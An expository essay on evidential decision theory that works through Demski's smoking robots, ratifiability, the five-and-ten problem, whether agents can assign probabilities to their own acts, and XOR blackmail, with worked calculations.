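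The claim that EDT misleads agents that can't see all their inputs is more controversial. In Newcomb's problem, EDT recommends one box only to these agents, and many people think this is good advice. Demski, who also counts Newcomb's problem against CDT, considers two responses. CDT may be a crude fix that helps in some cases and does harm in others. Or the usual causal picture of Newcomb's problem may be wrong, and CDT with the right picture would do at least as well as EDT in every case. Demski grants the second possibility for the sake of argument and looks for a case in which a hidden input clearly causes EDT to recommend the wrong action.

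### The smoking robots

Demski doesn't think the ordinary smoking lesion is such a case, because the story is inconsistent if everyone follows EDT and abstains. In Demski's replacement, the correlation comes about through the agents' desires.

There are two types of robot. Smoke-lovers value smoking at +10, and the others value it at −1 because cigarettes cost money. Every robot values its own destruction at −100. A hunter with a list of serial numbers destroys all the smoke-lovers and no other robots, whether or not they smoke:

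| | Smokes, destroyed | Smokes, survives | Abstains, destroyed | Abstains, survives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smoke-lover | −90 | +10 | −100 | 0 |
| Other robot | −101 | −1 | −100 | 0 |

The robots know all this, but they can't access the list or introspect. One part of each robot holds its probabilities. Another part combines them with the robot's utility function to value the acts, and the first part can't observe the second. A robot therefore acts on its desires without knowing what they are, and can learn its type only from what it does. Every robot also has a tiny probability ε of smoking as random exploration.

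As in the smoking lesion, EDT recommends smoking to a smoke-lover only if it raises the probability of disaster by less than 10 points. But here the increase depends on how often the smoke-lovers smoke. If they smoked only when exploring, smoking would not be evidence of doom, and they would all want to smoke. But if they always smoked, smoking would prove that a robot was doomed, and they would all want to abstain. So they settle at a rate of smoking that makes the increase exactly 10 points. Demski supposes that a little noise in the robots' calculations keeps them at this rate.

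A commenter on the post worked out the rate. Let n be the share of robots that are smoke-lovers and p the probability that a smoke-lover smokes, while the others smoke only when exploring. Then

P(destroyed | smoke) = pn / (pn + ε(1 − n))

P(destroyed | abstain) = (1 − p)n / (1 − pn − ε(1 − n))

If p is much larger than ε, almost every robot that smokes is a smoke-lover, so the first probability is about 1. The second must then be 0.9, which gives

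p = 10 − 9/n

This is positive only if n is above 0.9. With fewer smoke-lovers, an abstaining robot's risk is always below 90%, so proof of being a smoke-lover costs more than the 10 that smoking is worth. The smoke-lovers must then smoke so rarely that explorers of the other type provide cover for them. Write p = kε. Almost every robot abstains, so the risk for abstainers is about n, and the condition becomes

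kn / (kn + 1 − n) = n + 0.1

which gives

k = 1 + 1/(9n − 10n²)

The commenter confirmed both results with a simulation. For several values of n, they give these figures:

| Share of smoke-lovers | How often they smoke | Risk given smoking | Risk given abstaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.25ε | 20% | 10% |
| 50% | 1.5ε | 60% | 50% |
| 80% | 2.25ε | 90% | 80% |
| 95% | 53% of the time | 100% | 90% |
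| 99% | 91% of the time | 100% | 90% |

When half the robots are smoke-lovers, a smoke-lover that follows EDT values smoking and abstaining equally, at −50, and almost never smokes. One that follows CDT estimates a 50% risk of being destroyed whether or not it smokes, so it values smoking at −40 and abstaining at −50, and it smokes. The hunter destroys smoke-lovers either way, leaving them with −90 if they smoked and −100 if they didn't. A population of CDT robots averages −45, and a population of EDT robots about −50. This should trouble defenders of EDT who point out that one-boxers get rich, because here EDT's followers do worse.

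Demski adds that choosing a policy in advance wouldn't help, since the robot has no useful position of greater ignorance to choose from. One commenter suggested that the robots could rewrite themselves as CDT agents with direct access to their true utility functions. Demski replied that the robots that dislike smoking would refuse, because for all they know the rewritten robot would smoke, and the commenter accepted this.

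### Whether the case needs a badly designed agent

Demski admits that the robots are badly designed, but considers them a fair model of one way people are ignorant of their own values. Another commenter tried to find a case without this flaw. An agent can attempt a mission that is worth 100 if it succeeds and −1,000 if it fails, and it initially thinks success is 50% likely. It can give up 10 to run a computation that will change this probability to either 1% or 99%. Running the computation and attempting the mission only if the answer is 99% has an expected value of 0.5 × (0.99 × 100 − 0.01 × 1,000) − 10 = 34.5.

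The commenter argued that an EDT agent would be tempted to skip the computation. If it normally attempts the mission only after getting the answer 99%, then an attempt is evidence of that answer and appears worth 89. Demski replied that EDT conditions on everything the agent knows, including that it hasn't run the computation. Attempting the mission without running it is worth 0.5 × 100 − 0.5 × 1,000 = −450. The commenter conceded the mistake and concluded that the example shows roughly how badly designed an agent must be before EDT and CDT differ.

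### Whose desires the calculation uses

Johannes Treutlein, also commenting on the post, blamed the way the robots calculate. When half of them are smoke-lovers, a smoke-lover gets

V(smoke) = 0.6 × (−90) + 0.4 × 10 = −50

The 0.4 is the probability that the robot is not a smoke-lover, but the 10 it multiplies is what smoking is worth to a smoke-lover. Treutlein objects that the two factors rest on different knowledge, since the probability assumes that the robot doesn't know its type, while the utility depends on its type. Because the utility depends on type, robots with the same beliefs calculate different values, so the act can reveal the robot's type.

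Treutlein's corrected formula pairs each type's probability with that type's own utilities:

V(a) = P(L | a) × V_L(a) + P(N | a) × V_N(a)

L means that the robot is a smoke-lover and N that it isn't. V_L(a) and V_N(a) are the values of act a to a robot of each type. Both types now do the same calculation and reach the same verdict, so the act is no evidence of type. With n = 0.5, smoking is worth 0.5 × (−90) + 0.5 × (−1) = −45.5 and abstaining is worth −50. EDT therefore recommends smoking, and the case is no longer a counterexample.

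But the correction also makes every robot choose the same way, whatever its desires. Smoking is now better by 10n − (1 − n) = 11n − 1 for each of them, so they all smoke if more than one in eleven is a smoke-lover, and otherwise they all abstain. Robots that dislike smoking therefore smoke when n = 0.5, and smoke-lovers abstain when n = 0.05. This is sensible for someone who has no idea whether they like cigarettes, but Demski's robots were supposed to act on their desires even though they couldn't identify them.

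Whether Treutlein has corrected an error depends on what the utilities represent. If the 10 represents a pleasure that only smoke-lovers feel, a robot shouldn't count it in the possibility where it isn't a smoke-lover. If the 10 represents what the robot wants now, the original calculation is more defensible, because people often use their present wants to judge possibilities in which their tastes differ. Demski says only that smoke-lovers "ascribe" +10 to smoking, which fits either reading. So a specification for an agent that doesn't know its own desires must also include which utilities apply in each possibility.

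### A mirror case against CDT

Treutlein also argued that robots of this kind are just as much of a problem for CDT. Suppose again that half the robots are smoke-lovers and that the hunter destroys exactly those, but that no robot minds being destroyed. Smoking gives a smoke-lover pleasure worth 10, followed by an illness worth −100, which it escapes if the hunter destroys it first. Smoking is therefore worth 10 to a smoke-lover if the hunter will destroy it and −90 if it will survive. The other robots never want to smoke, and abstaining is worth 0 to every robot.

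A smoke-lover that follows CDT calculates

V(smoke) = 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × (−90) = −40

and abstains. Under EDT, smoking shows that the robot is a smoke-lover, because no other robot would have a reason to smoke. Smoking is then worth about 10, and EDT recommends it. Since the hunter does destroy every smoke-lover, those that smoke really do get 10, while those that follow CDT get nothing.

However, EDT recommends smoking only if smoke-lovers smoke more than nine times as often as the other robots. If the robots explore as before, and smoke-lovers have so far smoked only when exploring, a robot that smokes is still only 50% likely to be a smoke-lover, so EDT also values smoking at −40 and recommends abstaining. Smoking and abstaining each sustain themselves once established among smoke-lovers, so the evaluator has to specify what the robots expect other smoke-lovers to do.

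Another commenter thought that CDT was right about the mirror case, and retold it as a story about a magic sword. The sword guides good people to heroic deeds, which they value at 10, and gives evil people a terrible lifelong itch. People don't know whether they are good or evil. The commenter argued that if most people are evil, you should leave the sword alone. A real person might notice a warm feeling at the thought of wielding the sword safely and infer that they were good, but the problem rules out this extra information.

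If only good people ever want to take the sword, nobody who acts on that desire gets the itch, and good people who follow CDT miss out on 10. Anyone who counted the smoke-lovers' losses against EDT should count that loss against CDT, even though taking the sword seems like a gamble for someone who can't tell whether they are good.

Demski later described a more everyday example. A football fan forgets which team is their favourite, but almost always picks the right team's mug on impulse. Suppose there are ten teams, the right mug is worth 10, a wrong one is worth −10, and the fan picks correctly 95% of the time. Under EDT, buying a mug is worth 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 10 = 9. CDT ignores what the choice of mug reveals about the favourite team, so if the fan considers all ten equally likely, each mug is worth 0.1 × 10 − 0.9 × 10 = −8 and the fan doesn't buy one. Here CDT ignores useful evidence,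 which counts against the idea that it simply repairs EDT's mistakes.

### The gain rule and its successor

Treutlein's case persuaded Demski that a good theory should use the information in an act without treating the act as a way to change one's type. Demski tentatively proposed a rule for choices between two acts:

Gain(a) = E(U | a) − E(U | a, do(the other act))

For each act a, the agent supposes that it takes a, revises its beliefs about its type, and keeps those beliefs fixed while it compares a with the alternative. It then chooses the act with the larger gain over the alternative. For a smoke-lover in the original case, smoking has a gain of 10 and abstaining a gain of −10, whatever the agent believes about its type, so it smokes.

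In the mirror case, smoking again has a gain of about 10 if it shows that the robot is a smoke-lover. Demski thought that abstaining had a gain of 0, but Treutlein pointed out a mistake. Let r be the probability that a robot is a smoke-lover given that it abstains. Then

Gain(abstain) = 0 − (10r − 90(1 − r)) = 90 − 100r

This exceeds 10 whenever r is below 0.8. If there are equal numbers of each type and smoke-lovers smoke at least as often as the others, r is at most 0.5, so abstaining gains at least 40. The rule recommends abstaining, and Demski conceded that it achieved less than intended. Treutlein also noted that the rule resembles a theory by Ralph Wedgwood, and suspected that it could lead to circular preferences.

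In the same exchange, Demski recalled Jeffrey's condition that an agent should choose an act it would still prefer after learning that it would probably choose it. Vassend regards this condition as another way for EDT to imitate causal reasoning. Demski went on to adopt a version in which an act passes if, once the agent has learned that it will take that act, no intervention on the act would have a higher expected utility.

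In the original case, only smoking passes the test for a smoke-lover. In the mirror case, both acts can pass, so the test doesn't single out the better one. A robot that learns it will smoke becomes confident that the hunter will destroy it, so it is happy to smoke. A robot that learns it will abstain still thinks it may well survive, so it is happy to abstain.

If the robot uses EDT to choose between acts that pass, it may again choose an act just to avoid bad news. Suppose robots also assign a utility of −1,000 to being smoke-lovers. Smoking then has an expected utility of about −990. If abstaining leaves the robot 50% likely to be a smoke-lover, its expected utility is −500, so EDT abstains. Demski considered using CDT to make this choice instead, but found that this raised the same question of which beliefs the robot should start from.

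Demski also came to think that EDT and CDT can agree even if the agent doesn't see every input to its decision. The agent only needs to know how likely it is to take each act, provided that each act has a nonzero chance and nothing else influences which one it takes. When half the robots are smoke-lovers, a robot that knew it smoked with probability 1.5ε rather than ε could work out that it was a smoke-lover. Its risk would then be 100% whatever it did, and EDT would recommend smoking. Demski's case therefore works only if the robots know neither their habits nor their desires.

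With the same knowledge, EDT recommends taking both boxes in Neal's version of Newcomb's problem with a chance device. But if the predictor could also foresee the device's outcome, the act would still be evidence of the prediction, and EDT could still recommend taking one box.

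## What counts as the act

In the calculations so far, a has stood for something like "the agent smokes" or "the agent takes one box". But someone can decide to smoke and then not do it, or smoke without having decided to. EDT's formula doesn't specify whether the agent should condition on the decision or the action. Switching from one to the other can reverse the verdict when a hidden factor affects only one of them.

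In *Options for Decision Theory*, Mullen (2018) distinguishes three things that could count as the act. An outer action is something the agent does in the world, such as raising an arm. A decision is the forming of a mental state directed at an outer action. A trying is what happens while that state guides the agent towards completing the action. In one example, Mary secretly straps down Benny's right arm and then tells him to raise it. Benny decides to raise his arm, and he counts as trying because his nerves fire and his muscles contract, but the outer action never happens.

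### An agent that sometimes acts on impulse

Suppose an agent in the smoking lesion problem follows its reasoning 90% of the time and acts on impulse the other 10%. Its impulse is to smoke if it has the lesion and to abstain if it doesn't, but the lesion has no effect on its reasoning. As before, 20% of people have the lesion, and the risk of cancer is 90% with it and 10% without it. Smoking is worth +10 and cancer −100.

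If the agent conditions on its bodily movement, the values depend on c, its probability that its reasoning will favour smoking:

| c | V(smoke) | V(abstain) |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | −80 | −24.7 |
| 50% | −18.7 | −23.6 |
| 100% | −17.4 | −10 |

An agent that is sure it will conclude "abstain" could smoke only on impulse, so smoking would prove that it has the lesion. An agent that is sure it will conclude "smoke" could abstain only on impulse, so abstaining would prove that it doesn't. EDT recommends abstaining to both, but smoking to an agent that considers the two conclusions equally likely.

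Now let the agent condition on its conclusion instead. The conclusion is no evidence of the lesion, so the risk of cancer is 26% either way. After concluding "smoke", the agent smokes with probability 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.92. After concluding "abstain", it smokes with probability 0.02. The values are

V(conclude "smoke") = 0.92 × 10 − 26 = −16.8

V(conclude "abstain") = 0.02 × 10 − 26 = −25.8

and c no longer matters.

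A contributor to an online forum used an agent of this kind to defend EDT. Because the agent sometimes acts on impulse, its movements may have odd correlations with hidden facts, even with the laws of physics. But the contributor held that the EDT calculation should be treated as deciding only its own conclusion. Nothing in the formula requires this, so it is a claim about how EDT ought to be applied. The claim is reasonable, because the calculation makes no difference to what the agent does when the agent ignores the result. Ahmed used the same strategy in reply to van Fraassen, saying that the agent chooses only whether to try to smoke.

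The argument works only if the hidden cause doesn't affect the agent's reasoning. In Neal's story, the lesion affects which decision rule people follow, so the conclusion can itself be evidence of the lesion. Conditioning on conclusions also doesn't turn EDT into CDT. Suppose a predictor can foresee the agent's conclusion perfectly, and impulse overrides that conclusion 10% of the time, always leading the agent to take both boxes. EDT still favors concluding "one box", which is worth 1,000,000 + 0.1 × 1,000 = 1,000,100, over concluding "both boxes", which is worth 1,000.

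Mullen reaches a similar view of options by a different route. An option should be something the agent can actually do and believes it can do. Benny has no reason to doubt that he can raise his arm, but he can't, so raising it is not an option for him. Mullen concludes that an agent's options are typically decisions it is certain it can make. For agents that are unsure whether they can make a particular decision, Mullen proposes a more complicated account, in which some options are counterfactuals.

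### Jeffrey's ratifiability

Jeffrey used the gap between decision and act in another way. On his proposal, the agent supposes that it has finally decided on an act, and then asks whether it would still prefer that act to the others. Write a* for the decision to do a. An act a is ratifiable if

V(a | a*) ≥ V(b | a*) for every alternative b

where the values are those of EDT with a* added to K. Jeffrey's informal version was "Choose for the person you expect to be when you have chosen." Sobel points out that this revises EDT rather than defending it, because the agent now looks for a ratifiable act instead of the act with the highest V.

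The revision changes the verdict in Jeffrey's Prisoner's Dilemma. Each prisoner gets four years if both confess and one year if both stay silent. If only one confesses, that prisoner goes free and the other gets ten years. Each is nearly certain that the other will choose as they do, so ordinary EDT recommends silence, which means about one year instead of four. Jeffrey then assumes that once a prisoner's decision is given, what the prisoner actually does is no further evidence about the other:

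- Suppose the prisoner has decided to stay silent. The other is almost certainly silent too, so confessing after all would mean going free instead of serving a year. Silence is not ratifiable.
- Suppose the prisoner has decided to confess. The other almost certainly confesses too, so staying silent would mean ten years instead of four. Confessing is ratifiable.

The same happens in Newcomb's problem if the prediction depends on the decision and any slip between decision and act is independent of the prediction. With a predictor that is right 95% of the time, an agent that has decided on one box expects 950,000 from taking one box and 951,000 from taking both. An agent that has decided on both boxes expects 50,000 from taking one and 51,000 from taking both. Only taking both is ratifiable, because it has the higher expected payoff after either decision.

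These verdicts depend on what the agent thinks would cause a slip. Van Fraassen suggested that whatever stopped one prisoner from carrying out a decision to confess would probably stop the other too. The act then remains evidence about the other prisoner even given the decision, so only silence is ratifiable. Jeffrey still thought that the prisoners should confess, and he had given up the proposal by 1983. Sobel finds the variant possible but far-fetched. A slip would have to come from something like a stroke or a secret dose of a truth drug, and it is hard to see why these would affect both prisoners at once.

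Sobel prefers to make the objection with the popcorn problem, in which a subliminal signal tempts you to the lobby when there is popcorn. If you had decided to go, only something like an accident would stop you, and that would be no evidence about popcorn, so you would still want to go. If you had decided to stay, finding yourself on the way to the lobby would suggest that the signal had influenced you, so going would again look better. Going is therefore the only ratifiable act, although Sobel thinks you should stay in your seat. As with the metatickle, this result is doubtful if you know that calculation led you to decide to go.

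In Death in Damascus, the test gives no verdict. Suppose Death predicts Tereza's decision with 99% accuracy, and slips are independent of the prediction. Whether she decides to stay or to flee, she would then prefer the other act, so neither is ratifiable. In other problems, such as the mirror case with the smoking robots, several acts pass, and the agent needs a further rule to choose between them.

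### Acts of probability zero

Ratifiability also requires that slips have nonzero probability. If the agent is certain to do whatever it decides, then P(b | a*) is zero for every other act b, and V(b | a*) is undefined. Ordinary EDT has the same problem when an agent can work out what it will do.

Soares and Fallenstein (2014), in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, consider an agent whose behaviour is completely determined. A sufficiently accurate description of the agent and its surroundings gives probability zero to every act it won't take. Conditional probability is a ratio, so for such an act

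P(o | a) = P(o and a) / P(a) = 0/0

which has no value. EDT then can't compare the act the agent will take with any other.

*Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) illustrates the difficulty using a choice between a $5 bill and a $10 bill. Only the money matters, so the agent should take the $10. But if the agent is already certain it will take the $5, the expected value of taking the $10 is undefined, because it is conditional on an act with probability zero. If the agent's software assigns that act an arbitrary value below 5, such as 0, the agent takes the $5. Its prediction about itself was correct, so it never discovers the mistake.

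The usual theory of probability assigns probability 1 to every logical truth, so an agent that knows its own program and what it has observed should already know its choice. Real agents can't deduce everything that follows from what they know, but Demski and Garrabrant point out that such an agent may still deduce its own choice.

Christiano defended EDT in an earlier post, but in *EDT vs CDT 2* (2018) he counts EDT's need to condition on impossible events as an important argument for CDT. CDT avoids this problem because a model that specifies the effects of each act gives a value even to acts the agent would never take.

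### Small random trembles

The simplest fix is to give every act a nonzero probability. In the five-and-ten problem, even a one-in-a-million chance of taking the $10 is enough. The agent gets $10 whenever it takes that bill, so V($10) = 10 and EDT correctly recommends taking it.

But conditioning on a very unlikely act means conditioning on whatever would bring it about. Soares and Fallenstein imagine an agent that would take the best act only if cosmic rays hit its circuits. Suppose the agent would take the $10 only if this happened, and that it would then need repairs costing $20. Taking the $10 is then worth −$10, so EDT recommends the $5. The conditional probability is now well defined, but the agent has counted the cost of a breakdown against an act that doesn't require one.

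To avoid this, a designer can make the agent occasionally choose at random, as the smoking robots did. The agent mustn't be able to tell when this is about to happen, or it may treat the random choices as a special case and learn nothing from them about its ordinary choices.

An act chosen at random may have different results from the same act done reliably. Demski and Garrabrant give the example of an applicant for a security guard job whose interviewer can read the applicant's source code. Suppose the job is worth 100 and the goods a guard could steal are worth 20. The interviewer still hires an applicant that steals only through a rare random choice, so the recorded payoffs are 120 for theft and 100 for honesty. An applicant that acts on this record would steal reliably, so the interviewer rejects it.

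Trembles can also change EDT's verdict in Newcomb's problem, as the chance device did in Neal's example. An agent that conditions on its movement can settle only on taking both boxes if it knows what it has concluded and the predictor foresees that conclusion but not the trembles. Including trembles in a specification therefore requires stating what they are evidence of.

Jessica Taylor's *EDT solves 5 and 10 with conditional oracles* uses trembles without having the agent make them. The belief "I always take the $5" is self-supporting but unstable, because the slightest doubt about it makes the agent value the $10 correctly. Taylor's version of EDT accepts a belief only if it is the limit of a sequence of beliefs in which every act has positive probability and the probabilities of the acts the agent won't take shrink towards zero. Taylor proved that suitable beliefs always exist, and that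 in the five-and-ten problem they always lead the agent to take the $10.

The method can fail when there are three acts, which Taylor handles by splitting the agent into two parts. The first part either accepts 0 or hands control to the second, which chooses between ½ and 1. The best plan is to hand over control and take 1. But in one acceptable set of beliefs, the second part always takes ½. In the series of beliefs that approaches this set, the first part is slightly more likely to accept 0 when the second part would take 1. This works like a threat, and it still determines the outcome in the limit, where the probability of carrying it out is zero.

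### Doing the opposite of a predicted act

Another solution is a rule that if the agent can prove it will take a certain act, it takes a different one. An agent whose proofs are all correct will never have to act on this rule. A proof that it will take the $5 would make it take the $10, so the proof would be wrong. So no such proof can exist, and both acts remain open as far as the agent can tell.

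The rule is useful for agents that choose by searching for proofs, which have their own version of the five-and-ten problem. Demski and Garrabrant describe a program that takes the $5 if it can prove that this brings more than taking the $10, and otherwise takes the $10. Consider this statement:

P: If the program takes the $5, it gets 5, and if it takes the $10, it gets 0.

Suppose there were a proof of P. The program would find it and take the $5. P would then be true, because the program would get 5, and in formal logic an if-then statement with a false first part counts as true. The program can prove that a proof of P would make P true, so by Löb's theorem P is provable. Given enough time to search, the program always takes the $5.

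The opposite-act rule blocks this. The program could use P and the fact that taking the $10 brings 10 to prove that it won't take the $10, and the rule would then make it take the $10.

In *Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings*, Soares and Fallenstein describe a procedure with a similar safeguard. It goes through the possible outcomes from best to worst and takes the first act it can prove leads to the outcome it is considering. If it could prove that it wouldn't take some act, it could also prove that this act leads to the best outcome, since anything follows from a falsehood. It would then take that act, contradicting the proof, unless it had already found another act with the same guarantee. So it either gets the best outcome or can't rule out any of its acts. Soares and Fallenstein leave open how to extend this to an agent that uses probabilities,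 where the problem of conditioning on an event of probability zero would return.

Such an extension can make the rule paradoxical. Suppose an agent takes an act exactly when it assigns probability 0 to taking it. If the probability is 0, the agent takes the act, and if it is above 0, the agent certainly won't, so the probability is wrong either way. The rule for proofs avoids this paradox because the agent can't prove every truth about itself.

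The protection may be incomplete even for proofs. In the discussion of Taylor's post, one commenter asked whether the agent would always discover that an act has probability zero before finding a worthless proof about that act's results. A reply suggested that it might not, since the worthless proof could be much easier to find.

In Newcomb's problem, the rule tends to preserve EDT's usual recommendation to take one box. The agent can't deduce its choice in advance, so the choice can still be evidence about what the predictor foresaw. By contrast, the agent that knew its conclusion and allowed for unforeseeable trembles took both boxes.

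### Refusing the agent probabilities for its own acts

Some philosophers would say that the agent should never have had a probability for taking the $5. Wolfgang Spohn and Isaac Levi hold that people who are deliberating can't rationally assign probabilities to their own options or, as Levi puts it, that deliberation crowds out prediction. In *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction*, Levi discusses Wlodek Rabinowicz's distinction between a weak thesis, that the agent doesn't give any of its options a probability of one or zero, and a strong thesis, that it gives them no probabilities at all. The weak thesis would keep EDT's formula defined, but Levi says Rabinowicz's statement of it is false.

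One argument for the strong thesis relies on betting. If you are 70% confident of rain, you should be willing to pay up to 70 cents for a bet that pays a dollar if it rains. Rabinowicz explains in *Does practical deliberation crowd out self-prediction?* (2002) that this doesn't hold when you bet on your own choice. Someone leaning towards white wine might bet on ordering red, then order red and collect. How much they would pay depends on what they stand to gain, not on how likely they thought red was. Rabinowicz doesn't find the case for the thesis compelling. The argument shows that bets are a poor way to measure confidence about your own choices, but you may still have such confidence.

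Levi also argues that a rational agent who assigned probabilities to its options would be certain of choosing rationally, and so would already have ruled out every irrational option, leaving a theory of choice nothing to exclude. Hájek replies in *Deliberation Welcomes Prediction* that rational people can doubt their own rationality. Even someone who is sure of choosing rationally may need to deliberate to find out which option is rational.

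Hájek adds that we plainly can compare the probabilities of our own acts. A diner can judge that she is more likely to order red wine than red wine followed by port, and more likely to order either than a shot of petrol. Hájek also shows that a ban on assigning probabilities to our own acts would rule out other probabilities too. If you are sure that your twin will choose as you do, you can't assign a probability to your twin's choice, because that would also give you a probability for your own.

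This matters for EDT, which conditions on exactly such links. Suppose an agent in Newcomb's problem gives the million a probability of 95% if it takes one box and 5% if it takes both. If x is its probability of taking one box, then

P(million) = 0.95x + 0.05(1 − x) = 0.05 + 0.9x

An agent that thinks the million is 50% likely is therefore committed to x = 50%. So if the agent is not allowed to assign a value to x, it is not allowed to assign a probability to the million either.

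Without P(a), the ratio that defines P(o | a) is undefined for every act, including the one the agent will take. A defender of EDT can avoid this by treating conditional probabilities as basic instead of defining them as ratios, which Hájek has long favoured for other reasons. The agent can then assign probability 1 to getting $10 if it takes the $10, and 95% to getting $1 million if it takes one box, without assigning probabilities to the acts themselves. EDT recommends taking the $10 in the first case and one box in the second. But treating these conditional probabilities as basic doesn't determine what they should be. An agent that gave the $10 a basic conditional value of 0 would still take the $5, and the evaluator would need a further reason to call it wrong.

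### The circularity charge

In an online debate about the smoking lesion, a critic argued that EDT's definition is circular for an agent that knows it follows EDT. To evaluate an act, the agent supposes that it takes the act and updates its beliefs. Since it knows its own rule, it also infers that EDT recommended the act. How it should update therefore depends on what EDT recommends, which depends on the update.

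Someone replied that the agent should suppose only that it sees itself take the act, not that EDT recommends it. But if the agent is certain that it always follows EDT, seeing itself take the act implies that EDT recommends it. The reply is better if the agent thinks it might act on impulse or by mistake, though the evaluator then has to specify those impulses or mistakes.

The critic also raised a possible answer, which is to look for a fixed point, meaning a belief about what EDT will recommend that leads EDT to recommend exactly that. Taylor proved that one always exists in that framework. A definition that refers to itself in this way isn't necessarily defective, but like an equation with x on both sides, it may have several solutions.

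This can happen to the agent that sometimes acts on impulse. If it conditions on its movement, smoking has the higher value when c is between about 14.5% and 92.1%, and abstaining does outside that range. One fixed point is therefore c = 0, where the agent is sure it will conclude "abstain" and abstaining has the higher value. The two acts have equal value at each end of the range, so the agent could also settle at either end if it is allowed to leave its conclusion to chance. EDT's verdict depends on where the agent starts, because an agent that leans towards the better act will drift down to 0 if it starts at 10% but up to 92.1% if it starts at 50%.

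If the agent conditions on its conclusion, this dependence nearly disappears, because concluding "smoke" has the higher value for every c strictly between 0 and 1. If the agent is certain it will conclude "abstain", the value of concluding "smoke" is still undefined, but any doubt unrelated to the lesion is enough to make EDT recommend smoking.

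## When to evaluate: before or after the evidence, one act or a whole policy

EDT's verdict can also depend on when the agent does the calculation. An agent might rank its options before making an observation, or rank policies that specify an act for each observation it might make. In either case it uses less evidence than an agent that waits for the observation, and may reach the opposite verdict.

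### Transparent boxes

In the version of Newcomb's problem with two transparent boxes, the predictor puts $1,000,000 in the first box only if it expects that the agent, on seeing the money there, will leave the $1,000 in the second. Under EDT, an agent that sees the $1,000,000 should take both boxes, because doing so gains it an extra $1,000. The predictor's record no longer matters to this agent, because once it has seen the money, its choice is no longer evidence about what the first box contains.

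Now let the agent rank policies before it looks, and suppose that the predictor is right 99% of the time. If it finds the first box empty, it has nothing to gain by leaving the thousand, so assume that it would then take both. The two remaining policies have these values:

V(leave the thousand on seeing the million) = 0.99 × 1,000,000 + 0.01 × 1,000 = 990,010

V(always take both) = 0.01 × 1,001,000 + 0.99 × 1,000 = 11,000

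Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, count this case against both EDT and CDT. A predictor can foresee that agents who follow either theory would take both boxes, so these agents nearly always find the first box empty. If an EDT agent could commit to taking only one box before the prediction, it would pay up to $979,010 to do so. In the ordinary version of the problem, it would pay nothing to commit, because it would take one box anyway.

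### The blackmail letter

In the transparent boxes case, ranking policies in advance favours giving up money that the agent can see, but in XOR blackmail it favours keeping money. Yudkowsky and Soares credit the XOR blackmail case to Soares and Fallenstein. "XOR" is the logical term for "exactly one of the two".

A homeowner hears a rumour that termites have done $1,000,000 of damage to her house. A predictor who never lies and never errs finds out whether the rumour is true. It sends her a letter asking for $1,000 if exactly one of these statements is true:

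- The house is sound, and she will pay on receiving the letter.
- The house has termites, and she will not pay on receiving the letter.

The letter explains all this. Once she has it, paying implies that the house is sound, and refusing implies that it has termites. So V(pay) = −1,000 and V(refuse) = −1,000,000, and EDT recommends paying.

Before any letter arrives, suppose that the chance of termites is 1%. The two policies then compare as follows:

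| | Termites (1%) | No termites (99%) | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay if a letter comes | No letter, loses $1,000,000 | Letter, loses $1,000 | $10,990 |
| Refuse if a letter comes | Letter, loses $1,000,000 | No letter, loses nothing | $10,000 |

Paying protects no houses and only affects who gets letters, which go to 99% of payers and 1% of refusers. Among people who get a letter, payers lose a thousand dollars each and refusers lose a million. Among all homeowners, payers are $990 worse off on average than refusers. Payers and refusers are therefore each richer in one of the two groups, and the same kind of split occurs between one-boxers and two-boxers.

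The demand can be far larger. In the original version by Soares and Fallenstein, an artificial agent that trades shares assigns a 0.4% chance to a scandal that would cost it $150 million, and the sender of the message asks for $100 million. EDT still recommends paying. An agent with that policy loses $100.2 million on average, compared with $0.6 million for one that refuses.

EDT also recommends paying when the predictor is imperfect, as long as its accuracy is above roughly 51.3%. If the predictor is right 99% of the time, whether the homeowner pays or refuses, then the chance of termites once she has received a letter is 50% if she refuses and about 0.01% if she pays. Refusing is then worth −500,000 and paying about −1,100.

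Yudkowsky and Soares point out that the tickle defence doesn't help here. Even if the homeowner knows her own beliefs and desires perfectly, the letter itself links her payment to the state of the house. Ratifiability doesn't help either, unless the predictor foresees only her decision and not what she then does.

### Conditioning on the next act or on the whole policy

These examples compare evaluating one act after the evidence with evaluating a whole policy before it. The timing and the choice between act and policy can vary separately, because an agent can update on its evidence and still treat its plans for later as further evidence. In *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory*, Everitt, Leike and Hutter (2015) define two versions of EDT for an agent that acts and observes repeatedly. Let h be the history so far, a the next act, e the next observation and π the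 agent's policy for later steps.

- Action-evidential EDT predicts the next observation with P(e | h and a).
- Policy-evidential EDT predicts it with P(e | h, a and π), which also takes into account that later acts will follow π.

Both versions use these probabilities to weight the utility of each possible observation plus the value of continuing from there. Both are restricted to policies that the agent would still prefer when the time came to carry them out. The two versions are identical when only one act remains. CDT doesn't divide this way, because Everitt and colleagues prove that intervening on later acts gives no evidence about the next observation.

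Their example of a disagreement replaces the lesion with a parasite that makes people want to pet kittens. Half of all people have it. An agent can see a doctor, at a cost of 4, who will remove any infection. If it doesn't, an infection costs it 10. Without the doctor, healthy people always meet a kitten and infected people meet one 20% of the time. Of those who meet one, 80% of the infected and 20% of the healthy pet it, which is worth 1. Both versions of EDT recommend leaving the kitten alone, so the question is whether to see the doctor first:

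| | Skip the doctor, leave any kitten alone | See the doctor |
|---|---|---|
| Action-evidential EDT | −4.3 | −4 |
| Policy-evidential EDT | −3.5 | −4 |

The action-evidential agent goes to the doctor, but the policy-evidential agent doesn't. Everitt and colleagues explain that, before meeting a kitten, the policy-evidential agent already treats the fact that it wouldn't pet one as evidence that it is healthy.

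However, the −3.5 depends on an incidental feature of the model. When no kitten appears, the agent still chooses between two acts that do nothing, with a 50% chance of each. A policy specifies this idle choice too, so conditioning on the policy rules out half of the cases without a kitten. Everyone in those cases is infected, so ruling them out lowers the agent's probability of infection. Without the idle choice, the same formula gives −5.1, and policy-evidential EDT also recommends the doctor.

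The explanation fits a different calculation better. Suppose 20% of infected people and 80% of healthy people have the trait "would leave a kitten alone". An agent with the trait then has a 20% chance of infection, so skipping the doctor is worth −2. The verdict therefore depends on what it means to condition on something the agent would do in a situation that may never arise.

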